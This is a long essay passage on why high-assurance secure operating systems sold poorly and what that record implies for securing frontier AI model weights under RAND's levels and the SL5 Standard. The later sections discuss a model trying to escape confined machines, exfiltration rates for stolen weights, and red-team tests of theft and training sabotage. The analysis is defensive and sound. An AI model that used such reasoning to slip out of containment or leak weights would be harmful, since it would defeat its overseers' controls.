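A finished proof did not by itself bring seL4 a mass market. Heiser and Elphinstone report that L4 kernels run on billions of devices. These are mostly commercial relatives of seL4, descended from an earlier kernel and used in products such as Qualcomm's modem chips and the security processor in Apple's phones. The seL4 team wrote a new kernel because proving one not designed for proof seemed infeasible. Manufacturers had already adopted the older code by then, so its success is little evidence of what they would have chosen if both had been available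 at once.

### Proofs written by AI

People wrote seL4's proof by hand, and the program Isabelle checked it. Isabelle accepts a step only if it follows from what came before, so the author of a proof does not have to be trustworthy. An AI system could make thousands of wrong attempts without harming the result, as long as it eventually found a proof that Isabelle accepted. This makes writing proofs a better use of unreliable AI than writing unverified security code, where a mistake may go unnoticed.

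Klein and colleagues estimated that a kernel similar to seL4 would take eight person-years, two to design and program it and six to prove it. If AI did all the proving and people did the rest as before, the labour would fall to about a quarter of that. To save more, AI would also have to do much of the design and programming.

A test of AI on separate lemmas, the small statements that make up a larger proof, covers only some of this work, because somebody has already chosen the lemmas and invariants and arranged the code so that the proof succeeds. In the first stage of the seL4 proof, between the abstract and executable specifications, about 80 per cent of the effort went into establishing invariants. That stage also led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one, and about half of them corrected errors in the algorithms or design. To show that proof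 had caught up with software, an AI system would have to start with an unproven kernel, find the invariants, correct the design and keep the proof valid through several new versions.

Even if proof were fast, an evaluator would still have to read the specification and decide whether it describes the protection the customer needs. seL4's abstract specification is about 4,900 lines long. Isabelle can check that the code matches the specification, but it cannot detect a missing requirement.

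## Which explanation the evidence favours

Cheaper proofs would have rescued the high-assurance systems only if cost and delay kept customers away. The four explanations differ on whether they did, and so lead to different expectations. If the military model was at fault, customers would have accepted strong assurance once manufacturers dropped the model. If proof and evaluation cost too much or took too long, customers would have bought products that used the model once those products were cheaper and arrived sooner. If the government undercut its own market, an enforced purchasing rule would have produced sales at the high grades. If too few people needed such systems, none of these changes would have helped much outside defence.

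Later products allow a rough test of each prediction, and the results fit weak demand best. They also suggest that the military model limited demand more than the cost of assurance did, although strong assurance has sold mainly in small products or where a second computer was expensive.

### Strong assurance without the military model

Every Orange Book class from B2 upward required both the Bell–LaPadula rules and strong assurance. The Common Criteria separated the two. Its seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, EAL1 to EAL7, rate only assurance, and a plus sign means that a product also met some requirements of a higher level. A government or group of buyers can specify features in a protection profile, a list of requirements for one kind of product. Karger matched B1 roughly to EAL4, B2 to EAL5, and B3 and A1 to EAL6 and above. The table uses his comparison to sort products by whether they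 had the Bell–LaPadula rules and strong assurance.

| | Strong assurance (about EAL5 and above) | Ordinary assurance (about EAL4 and below) |
|---|---|---|
| Military model | SCOMP: A1, under 30 sold. Digital's VAX kernel: aimed at A1, cancelled | Compartmented-mode workstations, including Trusted Solaris: "B1+", specialised defence use. SELinux with classification labels: the same |
| No military model | INTEGRITY: EAL6+, used in aircraft. IBM's PR/SM: EAL5, used on mainframes. Smart cards: issued in billions | Windows and standard versions of Unix and Linux: the mass market |

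INTEGRITY is a separation kernel. According to a validation report reproduced by sec-certs, a collection of security certificates, a traditional security kernel performs all the trusted functions of a secure operating system. A separation kernel mainly divides a computer into partitions and allows information to flow between them only as its policy authorises. Its designers do not have to rank the partitions or forbid higher-ranked ones from writing to lower-ranked ones.

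Green Hills Software developed INTEGRITY for embedded computers such as aircraft controls, where a failure could be catastrophic. It became the first operating system to pass evaluation at the American scheme's "high robustness" level, according to Route Fifty's *Integrity OS awarded first high-robustness evaluation* (2008). By then it was already running avionics in the B-1B bomber and several fighters. Aviation Today's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020) also reports its use in the display system of a Sikorsky helicopter. The kernel has no file system, user login or device drivers, so examiners have much less to check.

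Green Hills took about ten years to build INTEGRITY and prove it in use, including about three years of evaluation. Digital spent roughly as long on its VAX kernel. NSA's *Common Criteria Certificate* (2011) for the aircraft version of INTEGRITY covers a single release of the software on one circuit card with one type of PowerPC processor. According to the fourth explanation, secure time-sharing systems failed because of delays and restrictions like these, yet aircraft manufacturers bought INTEGRITY anyway. They can keep the same processor card in service for years, and they aren't free to replace a flight computer with the cheapest one available.

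However, these customers had adopted the kernel before it had a security rating, and the Federal Aviation Administration had already certified it for some uses. They were probably paying for reliability. INTEGRITY is therefore good evidence that a company can build software this carefully and stay in business, but weak evidence that customers will pay for a security rating.

Green Hills also tried to sell the kernel for ordinary computers. It set up a separate company in 2008 and proposed running Windows in one partition and sensitive programs in another. It expected to sell first to government workers who kept several computers for different classifications, and hoped that laptop makers would eventually install the kernel for uses such as banking. The NSA issued the protection profile for separation kernels in 2007 but later retired it. In 2020 some avionics specialists still used it as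 a guide, while others thought it suited only fairly simple processors. The second group's doubt fits the fourth explanation. That explanation seems to hold for the general market, where the hardware is complicated and keeps changing, but not for aircraft that keep a simple processor for years.

IBM's PR/SM divides a mainframe into partitions that share nothing except processor time and main memory. Under its EAL5 certificate, customers may not turn on the few sharing features it has. Karger thought the product made sense because mainframes were so expensive that dividing one saved a customer a lot of money. On small machines he could see little reason to pay for isolation alone, because a second computer was cheap. This matches the earlier calculation that a shared secure machine is worth roughly the price of the computers it replaces. An extra computer is also a burden on an aircraft, because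 it takes up space and adds weight.

Smart cards, which carry a small computer on a chip, are the mass-market case. Smith singles them out among the products that manufacturers submitted to the newer evaluation schemes. Banks, telephone companies and passport offices have issued billions of them, and chip makers commonly seek ratings above EAL4. At that volume, the fixed cost per card is small. If the added assurance work cost as much as LOCK's, about $4.1 million, a company that sold ten million cards would recover it at 41 cents a card. The bank that chooses the card also bears much of the loss from fraud, so it benefits directly from the security it pays for. But a card runs only a few small programs, and buyers don't expect to add new software such as a database, so its success is weak evidence that the same bank would have bought SCOMP.

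A few makers of larger products have also reached these levels. *Common Criteria Certificates*, a list from the evaluation laboratory atsec, records EAL5 for the separation kernel PikeOS and EAL5+ for RACF, both in September 2022. RACF is the IBM add-on that received a C1 in 1984. IBM moved up, as the NCSC had hoped manufacturers would, but it took 38 years and happened on mainframes, whose customers seldom switch to another kind of computer.

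### The military model without strong assurance

Compartmented-mode workstations were desktop machines that enforced classification labels for people who worked with several kinds of secret material. Neumann calls them a compromise, given the complexities of multilevel security. He cites a MITRE review of five such products, all based on versions of Unix, from Digital, Sun (Trusted Solaris), SecureWare, IBM and Harris. They met "B1+" requirements, which were somewhat stronger than B1 but weaker than B2.

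At least one project, SRI's SeaView, replaced a planned high-assurance kernel with one of these machines. SRI was building a multilevel database on top of an ordinary Oracle product and planned to put Schell's GEMSOS kernel underneath. GEMSOS was not ready in time, so the project used a compartmented-mode workstation. The team had wanted A1 and had a use for it, but preferred a finished product with weaker assurance to a stronger one that was late. This supports the fourth explanation, though it is evidence from only one research project.

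Cheaper labelled systems did not sell widely either. Route Fifty's *Red Hat, Sun aim for security certification* (2005) reports that both companies were seeking EAL4 for their standard operating systems. They planned desktops that worked across many security levels, so that analysts would no longer need a separate computer for each. In 2014 Lipner judged that Trusted Solaris and Red Hat's SELinux were not in widespread use beyond some specialised national security applications, though he gives no sales figures.

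SELinux is used much more widely than its classification labels. Red Hat includes it in its standard Linux, and Google builds it into Android phones. Most of these copies rely on type enforcement, the table of domains and types that LOCK had used, and the manufacturer writes the table. Since Vista, Windows has had a mandatory rule, a variation on Biba's integrity model, that protects system files from less trusted programs. In his statement for Neumann, Lipner says the need for exceptions caused usability problems there too, and that Microsoft adjusted the rule over several releases. According to Smith, the firewall manufacturer Cyberguard used multilevel security inside some of its products. Customers seem to have accepted mandatory controls when the manufacturer set them up and kept them out of sight.

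Labels also burdened engineers. Smith needed six months on the LOCK project before he felt confident that he understood how a multilevel system behaved, and it could still surprise him afterwards. He found that the behaviour could change dramatically between platforms, particularly when the level of assurance changed. A company therefore could not assume that an application written for a B1 workstation would work the same way on an A1 kernel. The NCSC had put both Bell–LaPadula rules into B1 partly to avoid this problem.

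SCOMP's descendant, the STOP operating system, also ended up with weaker assurance. BAE Systems (2012) announced that STOP had an EAL4+ rating and would run on any x86 computer, real or virtual. By Karger's comparison, EAL4+ is roughly equivalent to B1, whereas SCOMP had been rated A1. One reason to stop at EAL4+, according to BAE's announcement, was that governments had not agreed to recognise one another's ratings above that level, so a higher rating would have had no automatic value abroad.

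IBM's researchers made a similar choice for different reasons. In *Building a General-Purpose Secure Virtual Machine Monitor*, Sailer, Jaeger and colleagues (2005) added mandatory control over sharing between virtual machines. Their change took about 1,000 lines of code, barely slowed the system, and could enforce any mandatory policy, not only the military one. They aimed for EAL4 and argued that the highest assurance was unnecessary on commodity hardware. They wrote that closing almost any timing channel would cost more than moving the virtual machines to separate computers. They knew of Digital's VAX kernel and its fuzzy time, and decided not to repeat that work.

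Dropping the military model helped sales more than dropping strong assurance did, though the evidence for this is moderate at best. The products differ in size, price and purpose as well as in security model and assurance, and nobody has published comparable sales figures for them. The labelled workstations may also have sold poorly because few people needed labels, rather than because those who did found them awkward.

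Multics offers a better test, because Honeywell shipped labels to every Multics customer and anyone could switch them on without buying another product. The price of assurance therefore could not explain why a customer left them off. If Honeywell's records or its former customers showed that most car makers and universities did so, the reason must have been that they did not need labels or did not want the trouble. Interviews could distinguish between those reasons. Van Vleck suggested to Neumann that somebody should interview people who had used labelled systems, such as the staff of the Canadian defence site that ran the last Multics.

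### Whether an enforced purchasing rule would have worked

Government agencies had to buy C2 systems under the "C2 by '92" policy, but no comparable rule covered B2 and above. The NCSC completed about twice as many evaluations at C2 as at B2 and above combined, which seems to support the view that high-assurance computers failed commercially because the government did not insist on them.

After 1990, evaluations grew much faster at B1 than at C2. Lipner warns that repeated evaluations of the same products exaggerate the rise at B1. Still, the difference makes it doubtful that the purchasing rule was the main influence on manufacturers, because the rule required C2 but not B1. A B2 rule would also have been much harder to obey than the C2 rule, because manufacturers would have had to rebuild their systems.

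The compartmented-mode workstations are a closer comparison. The government published separate criteria for them, and at least five manufacturers produced one. IBM had given up marketing its B2 system and Digital had cancelled its A1 kernel, but both took part. A clear government specification could therefore attract large manufacturers to a small defence market, at least when they could meet it by adding labels to a version of Unix they already had.

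The Department of Defense was probably large enough to support a specialised system at a higher grade. At the $50,000 margin per copy assumed earlier, a manufacturer that spent as much as LOCK and its mail guard cost would have needed to sell 640 copies to recover its costs. The department had more than two million computers by the mid-1990s, so an order of one copy for every 3,000 computers would have been enough. Five competing manufacturers with the same costs would together have needed to sell about one copy for every 600 computers. These figures leave out interest and the cost of evaluation, and assume that the department had that many places where people with different clearances needed to share a machine.

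An enforced rule might still have failed, since most offices bought separate computers instead of high-assurance ones. Aviation rules work differently because a separate regulator approves the aircraft, and a manufacturer cannot avoid approval by buying a cheaper flight computer. The Pentagon's rules applied to its own officials, who could waive them or arrange their work so that the rules did not apply.

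The evidence on whether stricter purchasing rules would have helped is weak because nobody tried them. Contract files from the 1980s and 1990s might show how many purchases asked for B2 or above, how often officials waived the requirement, and what each office bought instead. If most of those offices chose cheaper shared systems, enforcement would probably have created sales for Honeywell and its competitors. If most bought separate computers, stricter rules would mainly have sold more of those. A government could also run a direct test today by committing in advance to buy a fixed number of systems from any manufacturer whose product met the required grade. If manufacturers still declined to build them, the size of the market could not be the only problem.

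### Whether evaluated products resisted attack better

High grades would have been hard to sell if graded products were as easy to break into as any others. Lipner writes that from the late 1990s, evaluated commercial products "fared no better under attack than any others". The Common Criteria schemes were large by the time he wrote. In 2014, 17 countries carried out evaluations and nine more accepted the results. Smith counts 200 to 300 completed evaluations a year from 2007, most of them at EAL4.

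Lipner's claim needs some caution because he cites a 2008 conference talk about plans for developing the Common Criteria and gives no count of flaws or break-ins. He had also created and led Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, a process for improving security through the way a company writes its own software, so he had a professional interest in an alternative to government evaluation. But the people who ran the schemes came to a similar view, against their own interest. Some had begun to question the evaluation process by 2005, and the member countries eventually concluded that detailed examinations based on extensive design documents had brought no benefit.

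The American scheme, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), went further in March 2014. It had decided that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost, so it limited evaluation to specified tests of particular features. NIAP's *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems* (2015) was labelled a "significant revision". Manufacturers' certificates changed accordingly. Red Hat had sought EAL4 for its Linux in 2005. Oracle later announced a certificate for its own version of Linux, which had met the NIAP profile and, separately, EAL1, the lowest level.

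Narrow tests can also leave out what a product is mainly for. In February 2025, NIAP revised its rules on which products it would accept. *Understanding the Update to NIAP Policy Letter #12*, by atsec, explains that an evaluation must now cover a product's "core functionality", the main purpose for which its maker sells it. Encryption products had similar problems. *Computer Security Product Evaluations*, a page on Smith's own website, Cryptosmith, describes a 2009 discovery that many self-encrypting USB drives shared one fatal flaw. All had passed evaluation under FIPS 140, the American government's standard for cryptographic products, but the evaluation had not drawn attention to the flaw.

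These cases are fairly good evidence that a certificate added little protection to an ordinary commercial product, but poor evidence about A1 systems. In an EAL4 evaluation, examiners mostly reviewed software that a company had already designed for other reasons, and writing documents for them did not make that software smaller or simpler. The builders of SCOMP and BLACKER designed their systems around a kernel and proved that the design conformed to a security model. A system built that way might be much harder to attack, even if EAL4 certification made no difference.

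Little attack data exists for A1 systems, and so few were in use that the data would be hard to interpret. Suppose 30 SCOMPs ran for ten years each and nobody ever broke into one. With no break-ins in 300 machine-years, the usual statistical rule still allows a true rate as high as 3 in 300, or 1 per cent a year for each machine. This also assumes that owners would have noticed a break-in, though a skilled intruder would have tried to hide it. Many of these machines were in guarded buildings on closed networks, so a clean record might reflect their surroundings more than their design. The same doubt applies to the Multics system that NSA veterans said ran for 20 years without a security patch.

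The seL4 proof is closer to direct evidence, because it exposed 144 defects in code where use and testing had already found 16. It does not show how many of the 144 an attacker could have exploited.

Investigators could still run a fair trial, because the code of GEMSOS survives. They could give the same teams of attackers the same number of hours on the GEMSOS kernel and on an ordinary operating system of similar age, and ask them to move a labelled file to a user without clearance. Both systems would have to perform the same tasks, such as exchanging mail between two networks, because a bare kernel offers an attacker fewer ways in. If only GEMSOS resisted, investigators would then add the trusted programs that users needed and repeat the trial, since a secure kernel would be most likely to lose its advantage through those programs.

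## What the record implies for AI security systems built by governments

The companies that train the most advanced AI models have a larger version of the mail guard's problem, because they need to keep a model inside a protected building while its answers go out. They most need to protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights could run such a model for an estimated half a cent or less per 750 words.

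### RAND's five levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 specialists, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies. They then defined five security levels by the attacker a company could expect to stop:

- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professionals who put moderate effort into attacks on many targets
- SL3: criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders
- SL4: the ordinary operations of the leading cyber powers
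- SL5: the top-priority operations of the most capable states

Unlike the Orange Book's classes, RAND's levels are defined by which attackers a system can stop, so two companies can reach the same level by different means. This is harder to check, because an evaluator could see whether a system had labels, but nobody can know in advance whether it would defeat a foreign intelligence service. RAND therefore also described a benchmark system for each level.

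Outsiders have little evidence of which security level any company has reached. In 2024 RAND listed urgent measures, such as moving all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. Companies could have taken most of these measures within about a year, but had not yet fully done so. RAND also wrote that defending a model connected to the Internet against the most capable attackers was "currently not feasible", and that the necessary measures might take five years to develop.

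*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) found that the common security standards were not designed for AI training. Laboratories and data centre operators therefore either treated their sites as ordinary data centres or improvised their own controls. If a laboratory announced that it had reached SL3 or SL4, the public would mostly have to take its word, because no public body grades laboratories on RAND's scale as the NCSC graded operating systems.

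### What the SL5 Standard requires

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to make the top level achievable by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is its first draft. The acknowledged contributors include the security chief of OpenAI, the deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion.

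The weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", each inside a single building. The enclaves are part of a larger SL5 Network, which is not connected to any outside network. Only software that staff have tested and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Researchers run most of their experiments in the wider SL5 Network. A hardware device limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and larger transfers must go on encrypted disks.

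The table compares the main requirements with measures from the earlier period. The parallels are inferences, since Thiergart and colleagues do not discuss the Orange Book.

| SL5 requirement | Purpose | Earlier counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| No link from the SL5 Network to outside networks | Remote attackers cannot reach the weights | Separate computers for separate classifications |
| Hardware limit on data leaving an enclave | Smuggling out the weights takes too long | Orange Book limit on covert channels |
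| AI chips that deny their host computer access to their memory | An attacker who controls the host cannot read the weights | LOCK's hardware reference monitor |
| Signed code only | Intruders cannot run their own programs in an enclave | Controlled compilers and secure delivery at A1 |
| Five staff tiers and two-person approval | One disloyal employee cannot release the weights | Security clearances |
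| Quarantine and screening of incoming data | Attackers cannot corrupt the model through its training data | Biba integrity rules in the VAX kernel |

This first draft covers only measures that companies must plan years ahead. It does not require a proven security kernel and relies mainly on physical separation, as most Pentagon offices did when they bought a second computer. Kernels are still relevant, though, because the task force expects AI models to write and run research experiments in confined physical or virtual machines on the SL5 Network. Those machines will run programs that nobody has fully reviewed, perhaps written by a model that is trying to escape, so they need the same protection from hostile programs that Peters and Schell wanted. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned models among the threats but leave specific defences to later versions.

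They also name four areas in which a private company may not be able to do enough alone:

- Staff vetting: a company can ask for a disclosure form like the government's and interview referees, but it cannot search government files.
- Encryption: government bodies and their contractors can use NSA "Type 1" devices, which meet a higher standard than the commercial ones the draft specifies.
- Chip manufacture: the Pentagon's Trusted Foundry programme is open to companies only when they work for the government.
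- Accreditation: the company's own security chief certifies its buildings, and the task force asks whether this provides meaningful assurance.

### Few buyers with much to lose

Honeywell sold fewer than 30 SCOMPs. Far fewer than 30 companies train the most advanced AI models, but each can pay much more. If six of them split the $32 million cost of LOCK and its mail guard, each would pay $5.3 million, or about 7 per cent of the reported cost of training GPT-4, without adjusting for inflation. A specialised product with six customers could therefore cover its costs, which was hardly possible in 1985.

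This reasoning works for a product that the laboratories commission themselves, but less well for the AI chips that the SL5 design also needs. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host computer's main processor to isolate their memory, and commercial chip makers do not claim that their chips withstand physical attack. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that there are few suppliers of this hardware, which weakens a buyer's bargaining position. Lipner's argument about IBM may therefore apply to chip makers, which would have to redesign their main product for the few customers who want SL5. But the laboratories buy a large share of the chips, which gives them an advantage that the Air Force lacked.

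The task force's aim could also weaken demand. It wants companies to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to do so, which lets them put off the decision. That is sensible for a laboratory, but a supplier needs orders. Manufacturers lost money in the 1980s when officials specified A1 and then waived it, and makers of SL5 equipment could lose money in the same way if the laboratories never activate the level. A paid order for a few complete enclaves would be much stronger evidence of demand than security chiefs taking part in a task force.

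SL5 also cuts a model off from the public, so a company could not sell access to it from that network. Thiergart and colleagues argue that the value of the most advanced models will come increasingly from internal work, especially automated AI research. If they are right, an isolated model will still be very valuable. If most of the money still comes from online customers, SL5 will have the same problem as Digital's VAX kernel, which protected its users but had almost no networking.

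Even a laboratory that wants SL5 may spend too little on it, because other people would bear part of the harm from a theft. To take invented figures, suppose SL5 reduced the chance of theft by ten percentage points a year, and a theft would cost the company $1 billion and everybody else $4 billion. The company would sensibly pay up to $100 million a year for protection worth $500 million a year to the company and the public together. Some gap exists whenever the public bears part of the loss. Banks that issue smart cards have less of this problem.

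### One large secret and its exits

An AI laboratory has a simpler problem than the offices where the Bell–LaPadula model failed, because its main secret, the model weights, is unusually large. Frontier models take up terabytes, and their answers are tiny by comparison. Limiting the rate at which data leaves an enclave therefore protects the weights without anyone having to judge what the data means.

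Thiergart and colleagues do not set a limit. The table is based on an assumed model size of 2 terabytes (1.6 × 10¹³ bits) and an assumed 32 bits of ordinary text per token, a fragment of a word.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy the weights | Text that can leave |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 bits per second | About 5 years | 3,125 tokens per second |
| 1 million bits per second | 185 days | 31,250 tokens per second |
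| 10 million bits per second | 18.5 days | 312,500 tokens per second |
| 1 billion bits per second | 4.4 hours | 31 million tokens per second |

A limit of 1 million bits per second would let 625 AI agents each send out 50 tokens a second. A thief who used the whole limit would block all that traffic and be noticed, while one who used only a tenth of it would need five years to copy the weights. Copying a less precise version of the weights, perhaps a quarter of the size, would take less time. A laboratory running 100,000 agents would need a much higher limit, which would reduce the protection accordingly. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest sending out only final results, without the model's intermediate reasoning.

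The limit does not protect small secrets. A cryptographic key can leave in a fraction of a second, and the draft calls for moving larger files on encrypted disks. Someone who stole a disk and its 128-bit key would have the entire model, and even a covert channel slow enough to be acceptable under the Orange Book would leak that key in about two minutes. The key is therefore the weakest point of the transfer, though the draft includes tamper-resistant storage and a rule that two people must approve the key's use. Research ideas are also small, and RAND concentrated on weights partly because an engineer can memorize a model's design.

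The draft's rules for researchers' access may repeat an old mistake. Every terminal on the SL5 Network has to be inside a hardened "Red Zone". Only staff in the highest of the five tiers may enter one without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Read literally, these rules would require a laboratory to put most of its researchers in the top tier or have top-tier colleagues accompany them all day. The Anderson panel had counted clearing every user to the highest level among the costs that multilevel security was meant to remove. The draft does not mention this consequence, and later versions may relax the rule.

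Incoming data is harder to control than outgoing data, because a laboratory needs text, code and images from outside, and an attacker can hide instructions or corrupt examples in them. Thiergart and colleagues require companies to hold all such data in a separate area until automatic tools have screened it, with people reviewing what the tools flag. They concede that the best available detection is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. The reviewers' job is similar to that of the officers in Hawaii who had to confirm every transfer, most of whom found it a nuisance.

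### Who buys, evaluates and licenses

The United States government has again started with criteria. Its AI Action Plan calls for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is developing. NIST was formerly the National Bureau of Standards, where Walker wanted to put his evaluation centre in 1980. The programme for a workshop NIST held in July included talks on the SL5 Standard, a RAND standard for SL3 and the government's own framework (NIST, 2026).

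NIST's first draft for AI data centres appeared the same month. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) covers only access, management, computation and storage within the computing environment. It leaves buildings, staff and suppliers to a related project, yet staff vetting and chip supply are two of the areas where Thiergart and colleagues think companies most need government help. The guidance is voluntary, and it does not apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for them approve it. NIST, a civilian agency, writes the guidance, while the NSA controls the strongest encryption devices. Neither arrangement is unreasonable, but a laboratory would need both agencies to cooperate, and the NSA and NIST's predecessor competed for control of computer security in the 1980s.

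*A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), published by the law firm Wiley, says NIST's voluntary draft guidance may become part of federal purchasing requirements and general commercial practice. The Orange Book followed a similar route, and its managers left known flaws in the text. NIST could avoid keeping known flaws in its guidance by publishing dated versions and letting a company finish an evaluation under the version in force when it applied, which would also prevent "criteria creep".

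Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* reports that ETSI, a European standards body, has already published its own requirements for the platforms that run AI systems. AI laboratories with data centres on two continents could be evaluated twice, as computer manufacturers were before the Common Criteria, unless the standards bodies agree early to accept each other's results.

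Export licensing could also discourage chip makers from adding SL5 protections. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to some countries since 2022. If it treated chips with SL5 protections more strictly than ordinary ones, a chip maker that added them would lose foreign customers. Digital expected to lose foreign sales in a similar way if it built an A1 system. A government that wants the protections in every chip would have to license protected and ordinary chips on the same terms.

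### Chips that change faster than evaluations

Makers of AI chips release a new generation every year or two. The security features that SL5 requires take years to develop, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that companies must ask for them before the chip's design is final. BLACKER's evaluation alone took five years. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a laboratory that waited five years for an evaluated chip and then paid its original price would pay about 5.7 times as much per calculation as a rival with new chips. A company in a race would not accept that, so an evaluation tied to one version of a chip would probably fail for the same reason many Orange Book evaluations did.

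In the SL5 design, the shielded walls, locked entrances, vetted staff and the device that limits outgoing data can all serve several generations of chips. The data-limiting device is also small and has one measurable job, so it is the best place for the strict proof and evaluation that were too slow for Digital's 48,785 statements of code. AI-written proofs might lower the cost further. The history of INTEGRITY and smart cards suggests that strong assurance lasts longest in small products that rarely change. Applying strong assurance to this device is an inference from that history, and the draft does not require it.

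Buildings have the opposite problem, because companies are putting them up now. Thiergart and colleagues write that SL5 facilities "cannot be retrofitted on short notice". SecurityWeek reported that a Lava Labs study similarly found that an existing data centre cannot serve as the blueprint for an AI one. The Anderson panel gave the same advice about operating systems in 1972. With buildings, the government could act sooner than it did then, for example by paying the extra cost of shielding during construction.

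Rapid change also helps the defender in one respect. An attacker who needs 185 days to copy a model ends up with one that is half a year old, and the laboratory may have a better one by then. Military secrets could stay valuable for decades, so the kernel builders had to worry about very slow leaks. Laboratories can tolerate a slow leak of weights, but not of the research methods that produce the next model.

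### What a state can do

Governments played five roles in computer security between 1970 and 2000. The table gives the record of each, and the last column contains inferences from that record.

| Role | Record, 1970–2000 | Inference for AI data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Fund research | Produced the reference monitor and working prototypes, but few products | Fund work on chip isolation with a chip maker as partner from the start |
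| Build for itself | BLACKER and the LOCK mail guard worked; AUTODIN II was late and cancelled | Commission the device at the enclave's exit and let laboratories use it |
| Buy | Multics served the Pentagon, but Honeywell designed no successor | Order several generations in advance |
| Set criteria | Manufacturers learned a common vocabulary; 15 of 76 evaluations reached B2 or above | Attach criteria to a paid order |
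| Mandate | "C2 by '92" succeeded at a grade that most large manufacturers already sought | Require only measures that have worked in at least one laboratory |

Direct building by the government worked better than its reputation suggests when the government wanted one device for one job, but it worked badly when the government expected the device to create a commercial market. Officials who commissioned an exit device for a handful of laboratories would not need a commercial market, but they would need to pay to move the device to newer hardware, which the NSA was unwilling to do for LOCK.

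A RAND study of other industries favours a legal mandate when the danger is great enough. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, examined seven American compliance schemes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that effective schemes had capable leadership, clear requirements, a way to check compliance and penalties for failure. They then compared four arrangements for AI:

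- A law requires developers of high-risk models to meet security standards, with government inspections and attempted break-ins.
- Federal agencies buy only from developers whose security the government has authorised.
- An industry body certifies developers that volunteer.
- Companies regulate themselves, with government help on standards, intelligence, testing and staff vetting.

Mitch and colleagues rate the law highest for security, compliance and burden on industry, and self-regulation lowest on all three. They think a purchasing condition would reach only companies that want federal business, and that strict requirements might drive even those away. Experience with the Orange Book supports this, since most manufacturers stopped at the grades their existing products could reach.

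Their case for a law is weaker at SL5 than at SL3, because a law can enforce only what companies know how to do. If a law required companies to defeat a state's best operation, an inspector could not tell a compliant company from one that nobody had attacked yet. Inspectors could, however, check a tested limit on outgoing data or the number of people who can reach the weights. The fourth arrangement would also fill some of the gaps that Thiergart and colleagues list, because it could give companies access to government vetting. A government could combine the two by offering that help in exchange for inspection.

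### Baker, Lipner and the kernel builders

Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, wrote a study for Microsoft, *Cybersecurity Standards and Testing*, on what computer security can teach the people who will test AI. He says many experts were sure that the way to secure computers was to set standards and test systems against them. He calls this the closest thing to an answer that anyone has found in 60 years, but "at best a partial success". He connects its failures to wider politics and policy and thinks they may show how AI standards will succeed and fail. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* presents the study alongside others on fields such as civil aviation. Microsoft develops AI and would be subject to any tests, so there is reason for caution about its choice of lessons, though Baker's verdict matches the record.

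Lipner judges that the Orange Book did more harm than good, and he offers it as a cautionary tale for people who want to mandate better cybersecurity. In his view, it drew researchers and manufacturers into "blind alleys", including formal models of mandatory security, excessive documentation and controls that customers never used. He allows that international cooperation on evaluation may eventually change that judgment.

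Lipner's warning applies most strongly to rules that fix a solution before anyone has used it successfully. In the SL5 draft, the clearest example is the screening of incoming data, because the draft admits that adequate detection does not exist. If a government made screening compulsory, companies might spend years documenting detectors that a capable attacker could evade. The warning applies less to the limit on outgoing data, because engineers can measure whether the device works. Lipner was also not considering an attacker like SL5's when he counted the costs. Most Orange Book customers did not believe that a foreign state was trying to steal from them, whereas the AI laboratories' own security staff helped to describe such an attacker.

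The kernel builders reject the idea that the government asked for too much. Karger and Schell argued in 2002 that governments and companies were trying, without success, to secure weak operating systems with add-ons, "hardening" and intrusion detection, which watches for signs of a break-in. They still recommended a verified kernel. To warn about complexity, they wrote that the SELinux module and its example security policy, without Linux itself, took up about 1,767 kilobytes, more than 2.5 times the size of the whole Multics supervisor of 1973. They called the figures very inexact.

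SL5 assumes the same attacker they did, a professional who corrupts a supplier and waits. Thiergart and colleagues require companies to inspect components, question suppliers and encrypt links between sites with two devices from different manufacturers. But most of these measures are added around ordinary commercial hardware and software. Two manufacturers may also make the same mistake, as those of the self-encrypting USB drives did.

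Karger and Schell's argument applies differently to theft and to sabotage. A trap door in an AI chip could read the weights, but it would still have to send terabytes past the device that limits outgoing data at the enclave's exit. That device limits how much can leave even if every other machine in the enclave is compromised, so a laboratory may be able to prevent theft with commodity systems inside. The same trap door could alter a model during training without sending anything out, so the exit device would not stop it. The kernel builders' demand for systems that someone can fully examine therefore still applies to sabotage, and nobody has met it for a modern AI chip.

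A government could test part of this disagreement. Karger and Schell proposed judging intrusion detection by how it copes with a well-funded professional who is ready to erase the records and plant trap doors immediately. A team of such professionals could attack a working Weight Enclave with dummy weights inside. The testers would control the firmware of several chips from the start, as if they had bribed a supplier, and would spend a month trying to get data out. The SL5 draft calls for tests of this general kind but lets each company decide how often to run them. If the amount that escaped stayed within the limit, the kernel builders' claim would look overstated as it applies to theft. If the testers found a route around the exit device, the government would learn this before ordering more enclaves. Testing for sabotage would need a second trial, in which the testers tried to change a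 model's behaviour without the laboratory noticing.
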